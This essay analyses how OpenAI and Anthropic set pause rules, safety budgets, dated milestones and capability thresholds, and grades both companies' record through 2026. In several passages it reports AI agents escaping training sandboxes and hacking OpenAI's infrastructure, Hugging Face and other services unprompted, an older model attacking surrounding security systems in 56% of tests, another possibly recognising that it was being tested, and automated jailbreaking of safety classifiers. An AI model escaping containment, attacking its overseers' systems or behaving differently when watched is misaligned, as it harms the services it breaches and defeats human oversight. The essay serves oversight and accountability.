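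OpenAI's rule does not put one person in charge of pauses. It leaves unclear whether any of the three teams can order a pause alone, or what happens if the security team wants to stop and the research team does not. It also does not specify who can restart the work, so management might be able to overrule the teams soon after a pause. The 2025 proposal for a centralized AGI project was more definite because it included a designated contact for pauses. OpenAI writes that the teams are "expected" to pause, and describes the procedure as its current implementation, which it can change.

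The monitoring applies to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which the model uses tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, then unreleased, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use with tools. This commitment would be easier to audit than most other developers' safety commitments, because an auditor could check which training runs had monitors and use the alert log to compare the times of alerts and pauses.

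OpenAI later made it faster to carry out a decision to stop a model. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails. Almost all the delay in a 30-minute response would then come from people working out whether the alert was real. The system does not resolve who has the authority to use it.

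In September, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an OpenAI agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI took five times as long to stop the agent as the limit allows for checking an alert. But the limit starts with an alert, and an agent may have escaped some time before anything detects it. The incident would breach the rule only if it was already in force, the system had issued a highest-priority alert and the teams had then taken too long to check it. An outsider would need the times of the escape, the alert and the pause to judge this.

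### Measuring a safety budget

Owners also need resources. A developer can state its safety budget in several units, but each is easy to misread without further information.

| Unit | Invented example | What else an outsider needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | 10% of compute this year | Which compute makes up the total, and which work counts as safety |
| Staff | 50 full-time researchers | Whether these are new posts or existing ones with new titles |
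| Cost per query | Up to twice the normal running cost | Which uses of the model this covers |
| Months | Up to three months' delay | When the company would otherwise have finished |

Critics have proposed limits in different units. Hobbhahn's limits for readable reasoning are two to five times the normal running cost per query. Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, suggested limiting lost speed to about 5%.

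Hobbhahn's hypothetical company offers a three-month delay, while Clymer's limit allows a 5% loss of speed. If a developer normally needs 24 months to reach some level of AI capability, a 5% loss of speed would delay it by between five and six weeks. A three-month delay would mean losing about 11% of its speed, roughly twice what Clymer's limit allows.

The same increase in running costs can delay research a lot or not at all. A company with spare chips can double the cost of each query and keep its research at the same pace. If chips are scarce and AI agents do most of the research, doubling the cost could halve the number of agents at work, and the company might lose much more than 5% of its speed. The more a company automates its research, the more likely an expensive safeguard is to slow it down. A useful budget would therefore state both the cost and the delay a developer will accept,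 and say which limit applies first.

### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety resources in July 2023, when it announced a team that would try to solve "superalignment," the problem of aligning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead the team. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already secured to this work over the four years.

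Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These accounts came from people who had left or spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not publish figures to check them against.

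The pledge had named leaders, a percentage and a deadline, but no schedule for providing the compute over the four years. OpenAI could have provided a quarter of it each year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. After ten months, an outsider with complete records might still have been unable to show that the company had broken its promise. It was also unclear whether "secured" covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

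Ownership was also a problem. Sutskever and Leike were responsible for the research, but according to *Fortune*, other people decided whether they got the chips. An owner who has to ask for each part of the budget can't promise to finish on time. A stronger pledge would have set an amount of compute for each quarter and named somebody with the authority to reserve it.

### Why the two figures of 20% are different

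Three years later, in its August 2026 post, OpenAI gave another figure of 20%, estimating that monitoring adds roughly that much to the inference compute it monitors. Inference compute is the computing needed to run a model rather than train it. The overhead varies a good deal between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* attributes the overhead to the company's expanded monitoring.

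The 2023 figure was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured by a particular date, while the 2026 figure is a share of only some of the computing it does now. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when it makes the earlier pledge, which comes to 20 units. If the company later grows to 1,000 units, the pledge is only 2% of its total. If 300 of those units run models under monitoring, a 20% overhead takes 60 units, three times the pledge. If only 50 units were monitored, the overhead would be 10 units, half the pledge.

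The pledge was for research on a problem nobody had solved, while the monitoring is a running cost of using models more safely today. Neither can replace the other, because a company could monitor every agent without researching how to align more capable ones, or fund that research heavily while leaving its current agents unmonitored.

OpenAI's 2026 figure is an estimate, whereas its 2023 figure was a promise. The company has not committed to keep spending 20% on monitoring, and it would be odd to ask it to, because getting the same protection for 5% would be an improvement. For this kind of work, outsiders should care more about how much activity the monitors cover and how many attacks they catch than about spending.

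The estimate allows a rough comparison with Hobbhahn's limits. A 20% overhead makes a monitored query cost 1.2 times as much, well below the two to five times he would accept. He was talking mainly about readable reasoning, so OpenAI has not met his request by spending this amount alone. But at least one serious safeguard appears to cost much less than his limits allow.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the figure as a 20% increase in compute overhead during development. This makes it sound broader than OpenAI's estimate, which covers only the inference under monitoring. eWeek also mentions a statement by an OpenAI spokesperson that the company will not pass the cost directly on to customers. If so, the money has to come from somewhere else in the business, but the statement does not reveal where.

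Besides the compute used for the August measures, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in some of its training and "great cost and delays" to research from the new security requirements. It gave a figure only for the pause, so an outsider can't work out the total resources the measures required.

### What the companies' documents commit

The main policies mostly assign the duty to provide resources without fixing an amount. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources." Anthropic also plans to fund and complete ambitious projects to protect its models against the world's best-equipped attackers, but the policy sets no budget. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee is responsible for providing resources for the work, and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend longer-term investments that future models will need.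 OpenAI wrote in August that it was continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research, but it gave no amount.

These statements identify who is to blame if a safety team has too few resources, but nobody can use them to establish that it does. "Sufficient" could mean ten engineers or a thousand, and the people who decide what is sufficient also control the budget.

Anthropic commits to numbers elsewhere. Its policy requires the company to share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees. An auditor could confirm that by counting the recipients, without having to interpret a phrase like "a large number".

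An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this figure with a more general requirement to match the effort it would expect from a real attacker, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

An attacker might spend much more than 1%, so a company could meet a permanent 1% target and still underestimate what its model can do. A general requirement to match an attacker's effort is closer to what matters, but it is harder for outsiders to check because they first have to agree on how hard an attacker would try. A developer could use both by setting a minimum for the next six months, explaining why it expects this to be enough, and revising it on a fixed date.

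Under its policy, Anthropic instead publishes goals for its safety work and reports whether it has met them. It does this partly because it expects public pressure to help the work get priority and resources when commercial interests compete with it. Outsiders then judge the company by what it finishes, but they may not learn that a team was understaffed until it misses its goal.

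## Dated milestones

Outsiders can judge a company's progress only if they know in advance what it planned to finish and when. Milestones provide this information, with a deadline that is either a calendar date or the point at which AI reaches a stated capability.

A dated milestone is easy to check, but the danger it is meant to address may arrive before the date. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of dated safety goals, sets a deadline of July 1, 2027 for broadly strengthening the company's security. Yet Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

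A deadline tied to a capability comes sooner if AI improves faster, but somebody has to notice the capability in time. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the evidence remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies end. A company that waited for proof would have put safeguards in place too late, but Anthropic had already done so as a precaution.

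OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that preliminary evidence on August 7 suggested the company's Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Researchers were already using the model in experiments by then. OpenAI required them to move Astra to more secure environments, and the computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. A safeguard due "before a model has critical cyber abilities" might have fallen due before August 7, on a day that nobody had identified.

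The threshold for automated AI research is even harder to spot in time. Under Anthropic's policy, one way to cross it is for AI progress to reach twice its normal pace, plausibly because of automation. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A full year at that pace can be confirmed only after the year has ended. Anthropic can also declare the threshold crossed because it expects the doubling, but then the deadline depends on a forecast.

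A developer can reduce both problems by making a safeguard due on a set date or before its models reach a given capability, whichever comes first. Anthropic comes fairly close to this. Its goals have dates, and it expects to have finished "most of" them by the time its models can automate research, but it does not specify which ones might be unfinished.

### Outputs and results

Output goals require a company to produce something, such as a report or a prototype. They are simple to check because the item either exists or doesn't. Result goals require something to work, such as a monitoring system that must catch a given share of attacks. To check a result goal, somebody has to run a fair test, and the company may not know in advance whether it can pass.

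A company could deliver every output on its list and be no safer. Outputs are still useful when the company doesn't yet know enough to set a sensible target for results, as long as it sets one later.

### The roadmap and its first eight months

Anthropic had already published plans without deadlines in October 2024. It described many safeguards it intended to build for its next safety tier, including fake model weights to help it detect intruders, and called the descriptions non-binding (Anthropic, 2026).

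The company published the roadmap with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. Its goals are not binding either, but they have dates. The company can change them, though it says it will try not to make them easier just because it failed to meet them.

Anthropic's original roadmap had eight goals, and the company had added four more by October 19, 2026. As of November 24, the update log listed no later changes.

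| Goal | First due | Status on November 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met by April 2 |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29; no successor |
| Plan a research environment with extreme security | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Met |
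| Build a prototype that verifies where model outputs come from | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Check models and training against Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19 |
| Propose how governments can support evaluators inside AI companies | December 15, 2026 | Pending |
| Beat outside testers at finding ways around safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Pending |
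| Record and analyze all critical AI development work | January 1, 2027 | Pending |
| Publish proposals on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 | Pending |
| Make a wide range of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Pending; widened in October |

By its own grading, Anthropic met six of its twelve goals, one of them after moving the date by four and a half months. It dropped one, and the other five are not yet due.

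### The security projects

Anthropic calls its ambitious security projects "moonshots." The February goal was only to choose some and start work on them. The company started two, then set a separate goal for each.

One project was to work out what Anthropic's research would look like under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. The company was to have an inventory of the components it needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by May 15. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to September 30 to free resources for wider security improvements. It also said early discussions had made it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

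In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had the inventory, and it had done more than it promised by building prototype environments and running work in them to measure the lost productivity. But it had set physical security aside in favor of other work, and its log entry gives no estimate of costs or timelines. Fair-minded graders might disagree about whether the goal was met or only partly met.

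The delay does not seem to have ended the project. Anthropic now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future," but has set no date. When it announced the shift of resources in May, it did not say how large the shift was. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund had suggested that the company commit to minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals. That would have limited how much it could take from one project to speed up another, and given outsiders a figure to check.

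The second project was a prototype for verifying that an output came from a particular set of model weights, so that an attacker could not secretly swap or alter the model. Anthropic reports that the prototype runs on its live systems. While building it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which has already exposed one rare, harmless glitch. It now calls the work "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it thinks there are several ways to get the assurance it wants. The original goal was to "provably" sign outputs, and an outsider can't tell whether the new standard is weaker, or by how much.

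### A report with a deadline and a change without one

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention," which protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the roadmap's old wording, the company promised to write an internal report by April 1 on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. Within six weeks of finishing the report, it would either set a new goal or announce that it would not.

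The company finished the report on March 29 and announced on May 5 that it would not set a new goal, so it did what it had promised. It was also starting a major project to change how it retains data for certain future models, but it thought a separate deadline would add nothing because other internal processes would keep the work moving. That may be true. Still, the public deadline applied only to the report, which changes nothing by itself. The project that could improve safety has no public date, so nobody outside the company will know if it runs late.

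The policy goal was also to produce a document. Anthropic (2026) dated its Advanced AI Framework June 2026, ahead of the July 1 deadline. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the framework, calls for governments to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, with penalties tied to a developer's global revenue. In it, Anthropic concedes that its ideas for making society resilient to loss of control and automated research are less developed than those for biological and cyber risks. Anthropic had promised to develop and share proposals, so publishing them met the goal whether or not governments adopted them.

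Both new policy goals also require publications. The one due on January 15, 2027 is a framework for targeting the pace of AI development, and Anthropic can meet it by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one.

### Twenty-four out of twenty-four

The clearest dated milestone is in red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It also pays outsiders for finding "jailbreaks," or ways past such defenses. Anthropic aimed to have an internal method by January 1, 2027 that would match or exceed what the hundreds of participants could find together. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed, because this was a research problem.

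Anthropic built an automated system and compared its attacks with the best ones people had submitted to bounties the company ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026. The comparison covered eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, or 24 pairs. The system's attack was better in 23 pairs and tied in one. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic says it completed the milestone on October 6, almost three months early.

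This is the result of a test that Anthropic had described in February. The evidence is narrower than the score suggests. The 24 pairs are not independent trials, because the same eight questions recur and the classifiers are successive versions of one another. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic reported a comparison only for biological ones. The goal also called for a report judging whether the internal findings were more substantial in aggregate. Anthropic judges that they were and plans to publish a more detailed account, which outsiders will need to check the comparison.

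The score shows that Anthropic can find weaknesses in its classifiers quickly, which is very useful, but not how many it has fixed or how long that took. A natural next milestone would be a limit on the attacks the system can still find after the company has had, say, a month to respond. The roadmap doesn't include a goal to follow this one, although Anthropic's policy is to set new goals when it achieves old ones.

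### The alignment goal

The goal that Anthropic retired concerned Claude's Constitution, a document that describes the character and principles the company wants its Claude models to have. It was due on October 1, 2026. On October 19, Anthropic gave an account of each part:

- It had kept the public version of the Constitution up to date.
- It had assessed its models against the Constitution, and the evidence in all its recent model reports included interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.
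- It had tested its arguments for alignment on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended.
- It had checked a representative sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the Constitution, but had stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

The company had been less sure of the interpretability work than of the other assessments, but it was the testing on misaligned models that fell short.

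Stopping a check that never finds anything can free staff time for better uses, but the empty result is hard to interpret here. The check was supposed to find serious conflicts that Claude itself could detect. It would find none if the data were clean, but also if Claude were bad at spotting the problem. Planting known violations in the sample would help distinguish the two, and Anthropic's account mentions no such test.

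Anthropic called the goal neither met nor missed, and is "retiring" it in its current form while the company considers which goals work best for alignment. It has set no date for a replacement, so alignment is the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal. Anthropic still plans to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. It also still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time its models can automate research. That work now has only a capability condition as its deadline, which is easier to miss without noticing than a date.

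### Who did the grading

Anthropic set the goals, decided what counted as meeting them and judged whether it had met them. Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, had warned in the spring that the company would be "grading its own homework."

There are some checks on how Anthropic grades its roadmap. All full-time employees can read the unredacted version, so many people could recognize a false grade. Anthropic's policy also requires its regular risk reports to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review, but this covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not the quality of the work. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had posted its updates without examining the red-teaming comparison.

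Keeping the old wording online lets anyone compare versions and see when a deadline has changed. Anthropic had promised to update its public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. In July it "clarified" this promise, and the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the changed text. That is later than before, because training and deployment come after the text changes.

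The record also helps the company, because readers can use it to tell a correction from a quiet extension. In May, Anthropic (2026) listed September 15 as the target for the secure research environment, and in July it changed the date to September 30. The log entry from May already had September 30, so the earlier date was a typing error, as Anthropic explained.

However, archives only reveal changes in wording. Outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word on whether the prototype works and how thorough the alignment tests were.

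### OpenAI's dates

OpenAI's best-known dated milestones are for capabilities. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced two targets, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. By September 2026, the company wanted an AI that could assist with research at the level of an intern, and by March 2028 it wanted one that could do more as a researcher.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target "according to our measurements." It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To show how much its researchers use such systems, it reported that AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks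 that would take a person four to eight hours, which is compatible with the definition because it allows for human direction. But OpenAI did not publish a threshold for meeting the target, so its assessment is no easier to verify than Anthropic's.

The same announcement has no date for any safety result. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI," and that it can't assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities. It promises to slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the same day. Pachocki warned that reading models' reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them and that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The warnings Kahn reports include no schedule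 for fixing these problems.

OpenAI once did date a safety result: the superalignment team that it later dissolved had until July 2027.

Developers can set dates for research even when they are unsure it will succeed. Altman gave a date for an automated researcher when nobody knew how to build one, and Anthropic put a date on its red-teaming goal while it was unsure of success. Alignment research is hard to schedule because nobody knows which approach will work, but OpenAI could set a dated goal for monitoring without promising to solve alignment. It could name the share of planted misbehavior that its monitors have to catch before March 2028, and say when it will publish the first measurement. Outsiders can currently follow whether OpenAI is on schedule to automate its research, but they have no schedule for judging its progress on doing so safely.

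### Do dates push the right work?

Anthropic hopes public goals will act as a "forcing function," making departments with different managers and priorities work together on something none of them would put first. As evidence that this works, it cites the protections it activated in May 2025 to keep its models from helping people make biological and chemical weapons.

Those protections are weaker evidence that dates work than they seem. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the safeguards were supposed to be in place before the company released a sufficiently dangerous model, so a delay could hold up a release. If Anthropic misses a date on the roadmap, it has to explain itself, but it can still release models. Embarrassment can be an incentive, especially when every employee has seen the goal, but it is a weaker one than the risk of a delayed release.

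Deadlines can also make safety work worse. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It wrote that the extra time had made the tests better, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The three-day delay hardly mattered, but the longer interval also meant that a model could go unchecked for twice as long and become more dangerous in that time.

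A bigger worry is that companies will choose goals they know they can meet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that even the ambitious goals did not seem ambitious. He thought they addressed theft, misuse and bad behavior that models already show, but not the main danger of automated research, which is that AI improves so fast that people lose control of it. If he is right, Anthropic could meet every deadline and still be unprepared for that danger. The January goal on the pace of development addresses speed, but only as advice to governments.

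The record so far partly supports this worry. Five of the six goals that Anthropic reports meeting were to start, write or build something. Only the sixth, on red-teaming, set a standard for how well something had to work. The alignment goal, which included some of the hardest work, did not receive a clear grade. But part of this pattern arises because quick jobs naturally have early deadlines, and the red-teaming goal shows that Anthropic did not choose only goals it was sure to meet.

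January 1, 2027 will be a better test, because two of the more difficult goals are due that day. One is to build a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products. The other is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or models.

Both goals leave a lot to the grader's judgment. The investigations have to be "effective," but Anthropic gives no figure for this, and it describes the other goal as "moving toward" having "eyes on everything," which almost any progress would satisfy. The company could still publish a pass mark before the deadline, such as the share of known attacks the system must identify correctly or the share of development work the records must cover.

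## Conditional branches: what happens if the evidence changes

A conditional branch commits a developer in advance to a particular response if certain evidence appears. Safety frameworks consist largely of such branches, and twelve developers had published frameworks when METR compared them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the first version of OpenAI's framework, welcomed the idea of making development depend on risk assessments "in a prespecified way."

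### The parts of a branch

A complete branch has six parts: an observable trigger, somebody to measure it, a response, a deadline for the response, somebody to decide, and a rule for unclear evidence. The response should include the conditions for ending it. Without them, a pause could last a day or a year and still meet the commitment.

The invented monitoring plan above has only some of these parts. Its trigger is a failed test run by an outside team, its response is to stop the agents from changing code, and a passed test ends the restriction. The plan doesn't specify how soon the agents lose their access or who gives the order. It also has no rule for an invalid test. If half the planted attacks turn out to be faulty, nobody can tell whether the monitors passed, and the company could leave the agents running for months while it prepares another test.

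A rule for unclear evidence determines whether the agents keep their access until the monitors clearly fail or lose it until the monitors clearly pass. The choice matters in practice because tests for dangerous abilities often give unclear results, as Anthropic found when it tested its models for abilities related to biological weapons.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it opens up a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

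OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

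OpenAI prescribes the same response for all three kinds of ability. It will "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is a strong default, since OpenAI must stop if it is unprepared. But the condition for ending the halt is weak, because a company can specify a safeguard by describing it, long before it works. A separate rule does require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development, though, so a description alone would not be enough to continue. It is also unclear how much has to stop. "Further development" could mean work on that one model, on every model of similar ability or on anything that might lead to a stronger one.

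| Part of the branch | What OpenAI's framework provides at the Critical level in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A description in words, with no number for "many" systems |
| Who measures | OpenAI, with automated tests; outsiders if it thinks a release warrants them |
| Response | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| Deadline | None for the halt, though urgent cases can get a faster review |
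| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Unclear evidence | The group can ask for deeper tests, but no rule says whether work stops meanwhile |

OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. The final finding also rests on "holistic judgment." Using judgment is reasonable when a test is flawed, but it means that nobody outside the company can tell from the scores alone whether the halt applies.

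The timing of the tests has also become looser. In 2023, the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* called for tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tests before each covered release and, if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development, at "an appropriate checkpoint" that it chooses. A model could therefore cross a threshold some time before anyone tests it.

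The framework makes some allowance for doubt. OpenAI has to begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and models "forecasted to reach" Critical need additional protection during development. But the halt applies only when a model actually reaches the threshold.

### Safeguards still to be specified

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The framework has several pages of example safeguards for High models but nothing comparable for Critical ones.

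The critique also found the High standard too vague to be much of a commitment. Its requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk would apply to any dangerous model and doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The biological threshold is similarly vague, since it could describe a model that helps 0.01% of novices make a weapon or one that helps all of them. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests show only a lower bound on what a model can do, but it doesn't add a safety margin, which would require it to act when a model's scores came within a set distance of the threshold.

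In April 2025, the missing specification at the Critical level was easier to defend than the vagueness at the High level. OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. If it didn't, the default halt would apply. The halt only works if OpenAI treats the missing specification as a reason to stop and doesn't rush to write one when a Critical model arrives.

### The arithmetic of "several months"

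A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent," a phrase the framework doesn't define further. It can also reach that level by speeding up progress so much that OpenAI achieves a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for "several months."

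*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that this trigger comes too late, that nobody can measure it and that OpenAI alone decides whether it has occurred. Taking "several months" to mean six, the critique estimates that roughly three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the trigger was met.

The estimate of three years is a little high. Six months at five times the normal pace would produce two and a half years of progress, which is two years more than would have happened anyway. Three years of progress would take just over seven months at that pace. But the estimate assumes that progress jumps straight from its normal pace to the fivefold one, and a gradual climb would add more progress before the six months began.

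In OpenAI's example, a generation might take just four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. At four weeks each, a company would get through about six and a half generations in six months, instead of the usual one and a third. Even if "several" means three months, the company would have made 15 months' progress at the 2024 pace before the trigger applied.

The critique contrasts this with Anthropic's threshold, which requires only a doubling of the normal pace. If Anthropic waited a full year to confirm the doubling, two years' worth of progress would have accumulated, only six months less than under OpenAI's threshold. The thresholds differ more in how much further progress would occur while a safeguard was being built. If a safeguard took three months to build, developers would make six months' worth of progress in that time at the doubled pace and 15 months' worth at the fivefold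 pace.

The critique slightly overstates the measurement problem. It suggests that a fivefold speedup might already be within the uncertainty, citing an Epoch AI estimate of how fast the algorithms for pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) improve. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold range, so a fivefold speedup should show up in this particular trend. But many recent gains come from later stages of training, where the measurements are worse, and OpenAI has not said which trend it would use.

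The lack of an outside evaluator would be easier to fix. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 includes outside tests of the model's biological and cyber abilities, but none of self-improvement. METR's later study of research speed at Anthropic suggests that a developer can let outsiders assess self-improvement too.

The critique proposes that a company halt when METR's time horizon at 50% success passes two months, as judged by an independent body. It estimated that this would leave about two years to prepare if the horizon kept doubling every three and a half months. That estimate looks too high. METR had measured a horizon of roughly twelve hours earlier in 2026, and two months of full-time work is about 340 hours. Growing from twelve hours to 340 takes fewer than five doublings, or about 17 months. It would take two years only if the two months included nights and weekends.

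The proposal has a clearer trigger than OpenAI's and a better choice of who measures it, but it is weak when the evidence is unclear. To confirm a two-month horizon, METR would need many tasks that take skilled people about two months, and it already finds the ability to do such long tasks increasingly hard to measure.

### July 2026: a pause that no threshold called for

The first big test of OpenAI's framework began with a security incident rather than a threshold. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, several OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test their full abilities, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic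 governance of frontier AI, part II*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

The framework had warned, in its entry on High cyber capabilities, that models able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk, but it has no branch for an escape. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards aren't working as expected, the framework calls for checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it doesn't require anything to stop in the meantime.

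On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs containers, the separate compartments in which models execute code during training. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI also stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. Staff reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

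For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while other research continued. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to testing the new protections.

### August 2026: a threshold that might have been reached

On the night of August 6, after several days of new test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

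OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new security requirements. It also said it would have government agencies and safety organizations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the pause might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was using smaller runs to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and collect "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead. OpenAI had yet to move many other Astra workloads to more secure environments, and was moving safety and alignment work first.

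### Where the computing power went

In the week after August 7, the number of chips that OpenAI assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, on top of the sharp drop in July. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculated that this offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages are enough to work out the relative sizes, though OpenAI did not publish the totals. The table sets Astra's share before August 7 at 100 units.

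| Reinforcement learning workloads | Before | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59.2% |
| Other models | About 293 | About 343 | +17.2% |
| Total | About 393 | About 384 | About −2% |

Astra-class work therefore fell from about a quarter of this computing to about a tenth, while the total hardly changed. OpenAI thinks researchers switched some of their training and experiments to other models, and staff told it much the same. It concluded that when new restrictions apply, computing power will naturally go to other uses. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded that the figures measure how much a safety restriction achieves even when the company wants it to work.

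Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the restriction was for. The August measures were meant to keep Astra out of environments that were not secure enough for it, and they did that quickly. They would have been a poor way to slow the company's research as a whole. A branch that requires a developer to "halt development" without specifying what else has to stop could likewise put one model on hold while the developer does nearly as much training as before.

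A threshold based only on ability can move work to a weaker model that is more likely to misbehave. OpenAI later built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI hasn't said which models received the extra chips, and Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognized the tests.

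### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

On August 7 the framework still contained no Critical safeguards. If "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, the framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified some. OpenAI paused only part of the work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company's plan as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt."

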